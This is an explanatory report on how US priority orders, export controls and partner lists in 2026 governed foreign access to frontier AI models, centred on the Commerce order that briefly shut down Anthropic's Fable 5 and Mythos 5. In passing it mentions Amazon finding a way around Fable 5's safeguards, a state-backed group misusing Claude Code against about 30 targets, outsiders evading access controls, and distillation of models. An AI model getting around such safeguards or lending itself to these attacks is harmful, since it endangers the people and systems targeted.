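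The US government had reasons for putting Americans first. By February 2021 more than 500,000 Americans had died of Covid-19, and American taxpayers had spent billions of dollars developing the vaccines and building the capacity to make them. Other governments behaved similarly. In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's support, blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Once American demand eased, the United States pledged 500 million Pfizer doses to poorer countries in June. Neighbours and allies had to wait, but not for years, as Britain did for nuclear information.

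### What special status gets an ally

Canada already had a privileged position under the Defense Production Act when it was appealing for masks. The Act's general definition of a "domestic source" covers businesses that do substantially all the relevant work in the United States or Canada. In December 2023, Congress extended the definition to businesses in Australia and the United Kingdom, but only for Title III of the Act and subject to further conditions.

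Title III provides loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. Levin (2025) testified to Congress that the wider definition makes businesses in certain foreign countries eligible for that assistance. A British company making components for data centres could therefore seek American money to enlarge its factory. The definition does not guarantee the company any money, and it does not give British customers a right to buy American products or a place in the queue for them.

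Under security-of-supply arrangements, the Pentagon and a partner's defence ministry agree to help each other obtain priority for defence goods. The Pentagon can support a priority rating for the partner's order with an American supplier, and the partner asks its own companies, usually under a voluntary code, to favour American defence orders. In 2014 the Federal Register listed six partners: Australia, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. India's arrangement, signed in August 2024, was the eighteenth by the Pentagon's count. Canada has its own long-standing channel through its procurement ministry.

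If Washington approves a rating, the ally's order ranks equally with American orders of the same grade and ahead of every commercial customer's. But the ally has a right only to ask for a rating. When Spain joined, the Federal Register's *Update to List of Countries* (2015) described the list as "purely informational", with no effect on anyone's rights or duties. The arrangements also cover only defence goods, so a hospital in Denmark, which has such an arrangement, could not use it to keep its AI service running.

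A hospital's government might instead use the procedure for critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). The Act counts such assistance as part of national defence, so American officials could give a foreign health service priority, but nothing in the Act obliges them to. During a shortage, they would be choosing between that health service and American users.

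### A worked example: rationed inference

In an illustrative case, an American AI developer has 1,000 units of inference capacity, of which American customers use 600 and foreign customers use 400. A government agency then places a rated order for 300 units, which leaves 700 for everyone else. The developer could share the cut equally or protect its American customers.

| Customers | Before the order | Cut shared equally | Americans protected |
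|---|---|---|---|
| American | 600 | 420 (30% less) | 600 (no loss) |
| Foreign | 400 | 280 (30% less) | 100 (75% less) |

The government takes the same amount in both cases, but foreign customers lose 300 units if Americans are protected and 120 if they are not. If the order were for 400 units, protecting Americans would leave foreign customers with nothing. The priority rules let the developer make this choice unless officials tell it what to do. After a takeover, officials would also make this choice, and they would find it hard to explain to American voters why a foreign hospital kept its service while an American one lost part of its own.

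The example leaves out ways to reduce the harm. A developer could pause the training of its next model and use those chips to serve customers, rent more capacity elsewhere, or move foreign users to a smaller model that needs less compute per answer. Customers might then notice only slower replies, tighter limits or worse drafts. Leicht warns importers about this squeeze on supply, which is harder to prove or protest against than a cut-off.

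Hospitals cannot stockpile AI capability the way they stockpile masks, but a developer can return capacity to its customers almost immediately after a rated order ends.

### Does the Act reach AI services?

The US government has used the Defense Production Act once to regulate AI developers. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power, which is separate from Title I, to make them report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court has had to decide how far the Act goes.

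The argument for a wide reach starts with the Act's wording. Title I covers services as well as goods, and the Act defines services to include work needed for the use of a critical technology. Hosted access to a model seems to fit that definition. A developer that sells such access to thousands of businesses would struggle to argue that it does not supply the item.

The opposing arguments mostly concern orders that demand more than the company normally sells. A company can refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that limits on military or surveillance use are among those terms. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier cannot use its terms to escape a duty that Congress imposed. An order for a new version of a model, retrained not to refuse requests, would raise further problems. According to jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab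 who says they are not offering legal analysis, it is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make new products, even ones as well defined as ventilators. Officials could not specify the result of a training run that precisely, and forcing changes to a model's behaviour might also raise constitutional questions. Jhallard still expects a sufficiently determined government to get its way.

Congress may narrow the power. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but allow Title I orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Senate had no matching bill in August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The limit might not stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

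The dispute over new models and terms of service matters less to foreign customers than to the companies. A US order for 300 units of a service the developer already sells, on its usual terms, would avoid nearly all the objections in that dispute and still leave foreign customers without enough of the service.

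## The June 2026 order that took two models offline worldwide

Export law gave Washington a quicker way than priority orders to cut off foreign customers' access to AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. That night Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

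Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, three days before the order arrived. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend software against attackers.

### Friday, 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both accounts. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull its new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. A source close to the company added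 that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and that nobody had objected.

Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg (2026), the company would need a licence "until further notice" to export either model to any country or to give access to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. By about 10 p.m. (4 a.m. on Saturday in Copenhagen), users had lost access. Customers there had received no warning.

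According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials acted after Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered only foreign organisations and people who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so its terms allowed Americans to keep using both models.

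Blocking customers abroad would probably have been fairly easy. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, and a company usually knows which country its business customers are in. The difficulty was with foreigners inside the United States, because Anthropic can't tell a Danish engineer on a work visa in San Francisco from an American colleague.

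Many people also use a model through another company's product, without dealing with the model's developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, warned that the restrictions could reach internal tools, coding software and automated agents that send requests to the models in the background. Anthropic could not reliably check all these users' nationalities in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended access for everyone.

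AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) considers it plausible that officials meant to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used export controls because they were the tool available. The 1 p.m. demand to take both models down altogether fits this reading. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also reports an official saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If this reading is right, allies lost access as a side effect of a domestic decision, possibly without anyone in Washington considering what they would lose.

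### How service came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. That day, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence, and also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities, what it would take to lift the order, and who would decide. Allied governments needed the same answers but had even less power to demand them.

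In another letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Danish government, for example, still could not use Mythos 5, although a Danish engineer at a listed company could. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

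On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

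| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small group of selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US institutions, with other partners still under discussion |

Foreign partners did not automatically get Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to extend access to more organisations in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed permission under the June letter.

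### Security concern or political pressure

Some observers saw the order as a punishment. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation followed, and after the June order Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out.

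In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated illegally against Anthropic and that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But in a separate case, a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both cases concerned the Pentagon's measures, so they are only indirect evidence about the Commerce Department's motives in June.

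There is also good evidence that the security concern was real. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

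The weakest part of the government's case is the comparison with other models. Anthropic tested several, including rivals' models that stayed on sale, and found they could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. An administration official maintained that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

The order seems unlikely to have been purely a vendetta against Anthropic, because in the same month the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had much better relations, to limit its next model to approved partners. Hostility may still explain why Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that even a sound technical case would have needed a proper procedure for testing the evidence and choosing a proportionate remedy. Foreign customers would gain most from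 such a procedure, since they cannot influence the security findings or the quarrels between the government and the labs.

### The grounds for the order

The order was lawful only if export law covered the models, giving someone access to them counted as an export, and Commerce had a ground for requiring a licence.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert quoted by Reuters. The second, Section 744.22 of the export regulations, allows BIS to send a company an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

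Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Lutnick used it to require licences worldwide, which the firm calls unprecedented. In effect, a hospital in Denmark needed a licence because of what a spy agency in Moscow might do. The government could answer that hosted access is easy to pass on, since someone in Moscow can use an account opened in Copenhagen.

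The procedure was also in doubt. The House members believed that section 4817 required Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identified the models as an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. An ally therefore can't count on its friends in the State Department to stop such a letter, or even to hear of it in time.

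### Is a model a controlled item?

Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, and in January 2025 the Biden administration controlled the export of some weights under a rule that the Trump administration dropped that May.

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm adds that the letter identified no other item whose development, production or use required the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software already widely available.

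The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he calls its authority plausible and considers whether a model's answers could be controlled technology. If an answer contained the information needed to build software for cyberattacks, sending it to a foreigner might be an export in the ordinary sense. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers. The company and the government disagreed about whether they were. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention answers.

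### Is hosted access an export?

This part of the argument matters most to foreign customers, because many of them have only hosted access. Until June 2026, BIS had treated hosted services as outside its jurisdiction. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry rely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website after the June order.

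BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users never see its weights, design or source code. Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way.

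The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same logic, a model's answers should not each count as a release of the model just because someone might use them to copy it. This argument works well for foreigners in the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because the exclusion is part of the deemed-export rule, and copying a model through its answers may also be more practical than reconstructing source code.

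In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending on 30 June. Critics of the order argue that Congress would not need this law if Commerce already had the power. That is some evidence for their view, but legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. If the bill became law, it would largely remove the best objection to the June order.

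Lawyers disagreed about the order as a whole. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which courts had previously extended to published code. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model, useful to both civilians and armies, is just the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument about what the law should cover, but the critics seem to have had the better case about what the rules did cover in June 2026, at least for hosted access.

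Even so, a defeat in court might only have led the government to use another law. The Treasury already restricts certain cloud services through its sanctions on Russia, which rest on an emergency-powers statute. But that statute exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review's essay, that route is even weaker.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

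The first court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement, arguing mainly that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers.

Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform" in its complaint, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That was a strong claim, since the model had been available for three days. But Legion was well placed to sue because it was an American company that had lost something it had paid for.

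Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored service, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore did not settle whether a model is a controlled item or whether hosted access is an export.

A similar cut-off could easily happen again. It would harm customers within days, while a lawsuit usually takes months, and the government can remove a customer's reason to sue by lifting the order. The threat of another letter also puts pressure on companies, and the government doesn't need a judge's approval to make it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for releasing new models. One person familiar with the June order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime."

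### What customers and staff lost

Customers lost Fable 5, their newest model, but could still use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open-weight models. There is little public evidence of which models they switched to. Greenberg Traurig told customers to find every tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, redirect it, and check whether their own rules or promises to clients allowed the substitute. If a company's software automatically adopted the latest model, a service could have failed without the company knowing that the service depended on Fable 5.

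A week into the shutdown, AI Frontiers argued that Europe was not much worse off because most work in its economy did not need the strongest model, GPT-5.5 was comparable, and open models were only months behind. It added that European public services had not yet built American models deeply into their systems. It said the harm would grow only if the restrictions lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened.

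This is probably right about those 18 days, but they were a mild test, because the order covered two models from one company and almost nobody had had time to depend on them. If the Danish hospital used an older model, it would have noticed nothing. An order covering every Anthropic model would have sent customers rushing to OpenAI and Google. An order covering all three companies would have left them with open models and whatever smaller developers could supply. The June order is weak evidence of what would happen in either case.

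Security teams lost more. Earlier in June, Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to Mythos, and many were using it to find weaknesses in their systems and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers learned to use such models fully. Losing Mythos for two weeks left them with even less time. Foreign organisations were without it for longer because the exemption of 26 June covered only American ones.

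According to AI Frontiers, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. But a European ban would deprive European defenders of the models without stopping attackers elsewhere who had them.

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working with the company's own newest models. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The 26 June letter let these employees use Mythos 5 again, but they could not use Fable 5 until the end of the month. AI Frontiers expected the controls to be short-lived, partly because continuing to keep foreign employees out would have been close to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. Foreign employees regained access before any foreign customer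 did, which suggests that the US government responds faster to people its own industry needs.

The greater damage may have been to trust in American suppliers. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, predicted in Fortune (2026) that the standoff would end quickly, that another would follow within weeks, and that foreign customers might move towards models made in their own countries. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Such reactions put political pressure on Washington, though it is hard to know how much they contributed to the withdrawal.

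### If the government had owned Anthropic

Under state ownership, the dispute over licences would not have mattered, because the government could have decided not to serve foreigners. Commerce needed an export law in June because Anthropic wanted to serve them and the government wanted to stop it. The gaps in the law that Legion tried to use, such as the old BIS opinions on cloud software, protect customers only while the supplier wants to serve them.

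Anthropic was on its customers' side in June, at least for commercial reasons. It published its objections the same night, tested the government's evidence against other models, and sent staff to argue the case in Washington. This did not prevent the shutdown, but it gave outsiders something to check the official account against, and the talks produced changes that allowed the models to return. After a takeover, government-appointed managers would be much less likely to contradict the government in public, and a state-owned lab would be very unlikely to sue it. Customers could still sue for breach of contract, but, as with priority orders, winning would probably not restore the service.

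Some resistance might survive inside the government, since the Treasury would notice the lost revenue and diplomats would hear from angry allies. But these arguments would happen in private, and foreign customers could not take part.

A government-run lab might also be able to check users' nationality. The state already holds passport, visa and immigration records, and it could require users to prove their identity before they log in. Such a system would be slow to build and unpopular, and people would find ways to lend or sell their accounts. But if the checks worked, the government could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters would have reason to complain. In June, American companies lost the models along with everyone else, and within days American executives and members of Congress were demanding answers.

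## Chosen partners: how access was rationed in 2026

A government can give some foreigners access and exclude the rest by listing the ones it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest cybersecurity models only to organisations on lists that the companies at first drew up themselves. By July the White House was reportedly deciding who went on the lists, and allied governments had no published criteria to meet.

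### Project Glasswing

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, traces rationed access back to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages for fear of disinformation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the idea to Mythos Preview, a model the company had judged too dangerous for the general public. From early April 2026, about 50 organisations used the model to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

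The programme was meant to give Glasswing members time to repair flaws before attackers had models strong enough to exploit them. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as its own within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

On 2 June Anthropic offered places to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which would bring the total to about 200. It favoured companies and nonprofits that many others rely on, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An ordinary Danish hospital would be too small to qualify, but it would benefit if the maker of its records software were admitted. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

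Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a partial list of their countries, which the Financial Times obtained from an unnamed source. The 14 countries listed are all friendly to the United States and include Japan, South Korea, India and Australia.

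The US government already had some influence at this stage, since Anthropic had consulted it and others for several weeks before the expansion. But the company still made the choice, and planned to add more members overseas. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools. On that estimate, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand at best.

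### The European Union's wait

European companies got places before the EU's own institutions did. The EU wanted access to Mythos so it could study the model's implications. Security experts feared at the time that such a model could make attacks on banks much more powerful. In early June, two months after Glasswing began, The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was set to get access. The two sides were still negotiating the terms.

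On 1 July, the day after Commerce withdrew its June order, the European Commission was still hoping for access after waiting almost three months. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

In the meantime the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, as a substitute. After a takeover it could not count on having one, since the same officials would control both companies.

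Washington was only one cause of the delay. The EU's AI Act allows its AI Office to demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to open their models to a body that also regulates them. Even if the AI Office used that power, it would only get to inspect the model, whereas a Glasswing member can run it on its own software every day.

### Talks at the G7 summit

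The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian three days after the June order. Three diplomats told Reuters that, at the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed with Lutnick an arrangement in which Washington would let selected "trusted partners" use the restricted models (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The White House confirmed only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

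One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved Denmark, the Danish government could perhaps extend access to its hospitals and power companies. If Washington approved companies one by one, a large Danish shipping firm might get the model while the Danish government did not. The second method would be safer for the United States because officials could check each user's security. It would also let them deal with an ally's companies without going through its government.

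RUSI reported that the summit produced nothing conclusive. Lutnick's first list of approved users, on 26 June, contained only American institutions, so the talks had not restored any foreign partner's access by then.

### GPT-5.6 and the NATO summit

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) says the government had asked it to, while Axios says the company was forced to stagger the release. Either way, the government limited access much as it had in Anthropic's case, but without a formal prohibition. Customers who lost Fable 5 could at least sue over Lutnick's letter, but those waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge and no contract for the model.

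Allied access to frontier AI was still an issue when Trump went to the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European allies had been pressing for access to Mythos for months, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. Her point is reasonable for an alliance with connected networks, because a flaw in one country's systems can expose another's. But Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official meetings to barely mention the subject.

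Washington had reasons to be slow. In a government test, Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, and American agencies were trying it out for digital espionage as well as defence. Any ally that received the model without restrictions could use it for the same purposes, including against the United States. An ally with poor security could also lose control of it to someone more dangerous.

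### Who picks the partners

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's programme, Gold Eagle, affects both Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

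Both accounts could be true, since a developer may be free to stay out of the programme and still have good reason to join after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June. RUSI adds that closeness to the government is commercially valuable, and that a company negotiating alone is easier to pressure than an industry with a common standard. Still, the claim that officials had the final say rests on two unnamed people, and the government has not published the document that might settle the question.

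If CNBC's account is right, a foreign organisation has to satisfy both the company and the White House. After a takeover, it would have to satisfy only the government. An ally in favour with Washington might get access more quickly, but other allies would lose the support of a company that wanted more members abroad.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The government's role comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to devise a secret test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency then sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

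The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and choose those other partners jointly with the government.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected partners, which may be long before the public release. Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March and gives the government the full 30 days. A Japanese power company on the list could start using it around 31 March, but the Danish hospital would have to wait for the general release, if there was one. Anthropic estimates that rivals need 6 to 12 months to match such a model, so the power company would have lost between a twelfth and a sixth of its head start.

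The order does not mention foreign governments, either as possible partners or as ones to exclude. It does direct officials to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. A hospital in Denmark has no similar provision to cite when it asks for help. The order creates no enforceable rights for anyone, so an organisation that lost its place could not sue under it.

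One clause of the order bars reading it as authority for a mandatory licensing system, but another preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws. Commerce relied on such powers for its June letter. Foreign customers could easily have mistaken the first clause for a promise that licences were not coming.

The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. A month later it was still secret. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

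The answer to the last question could change existing practice. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had Britain's AI Security Institute test its safeguards alongside the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A ban on sharing would end such tests, and a rule that the US government goes first would only delay them. Partners also cannot predict which future models the framework will affect, because the threshold is classified.

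The government has good reasons to keep the threshold secret. If it published the test, hostile governments would learn what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could tune their models to fall just below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the procedure. The government could publish who may become a partner, who decides and how to appeal without revealing anything about the test. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process, so that both sides apply similar standards rather than "having something that gets imposed".

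A later agreement dealt with how AI companies check themselves and gave foreign governments no say over access. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also planned a body of about ten people to watch over the effort. The accord suggests that the steps might later become law, which would at least produce a public text.

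### Who got what

The public record of who got which model is incomplete, partly because Anthropic did not name the new members of Glasswing. The dates for those members are when they were offered access, since each had to pass a security check before using the model.

| Who | What | When (2026) | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and a few other countries | Evaluation of Mythos | Before most allies | Anthropic |
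| Organisations in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea | Mythos Preview, to check software | Offered 2 June | Anthropic, after consulting the US government |
| Organisations in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland | Mythos Preview, to check software | Offered 2 June | Anthropic, after consulting the US government |
| EU institutions | GPT-5.5-Cyber, while still seeking Mythos | By 1 July | OpenAI, under its own access programme |
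| More than 100 US institutions | Mythos 5 | 26 June | Commerce Department |
| Selected OpenAI partners | GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request |

Anthropic seems to have cared more about whether many people depended on a partner's software than about how close its government was to Washington. India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, had organisations on the June list while the EU's own agency was still negotiating. Officials choosing partners after a takeover might well give more weight to closeness to Washington.

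### Pax Silica

In late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other AI inputs. Washington was thus asking Europe to help secure these inputs while denying it access to the best models. Axios does not report any promise of model access in return.

The Europeans may have given up some bargaining power by joining. In 1948 Britain at least withheld its uranium until the Americans agreed to share some nuclear information. But membership could also help the Europeans by giving them a regular forum to ask for access. At about the same time, an EU delegation was in the United States to prepare a wider dialogue on technology, expected to cover frontier models as well as chips. Regnier said the EU would not negotiate over its own legislation.

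A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, thought governments would join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to the American models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### Will access split into tiers?

Chicago Policy Review predicts that countries will get different versions of the same American systems. The closest allies, such as Japan, Britain and Australia, would bargain for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. Others would get weaker versions, with closer monitoring and less notice before losing access.

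The argument depends on the provider's continuing control over a hosted model. The provider can remove a tool, lower a limit or delay an update for one country's users at any time, whereas a machine is hard to make worse once a company has shipped it abroad. The United States also has a commercial reason to prefer tiers to a general ban, since sales of ordinary models abroad help pay for the next generation and keep other countries using American technology.

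The events of 2026 support part of this prediction. Vetted organisations had Mythos while everyone else used weaker or better-guarded models. But Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July, with no separate version for foreigners. The remaining restrictions were on models with fewer safeguards, and they kept out most Americans too. So far, the tiers have depended more on what a user might do with a model than on the user's nationality.

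The security case for such tiers is strong. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic described how a Chinese state-backed group manipulated its Claude Code software in 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic also acknowledged that outsiders had got around its access controls and that it had reported compliance failures to the authorities. Every organisation added to a list brings more staff whose accounts an attacker could steal. A short list also lets a developer give defenders a version with fewer safeguards, which it could not responsibly offer to everyone.

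RUSI, by contrast, argues that keeping the best models from allies would not have stopped the same attack, because the group used a model that anyone could buy and added its own tools. Basic measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing might have helped more. The commentary accepts that tiers of access can be justified, and objects mainly to secret criteria and the lack of recourse for those left out.

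The pressure Washington can apply through tiers depends on two conditions, which Chicago Policy Review also sets out. American models must stay far enough ahead to be worth bargaining for, and allies must believe supply will continue if they keep their side of the deal.

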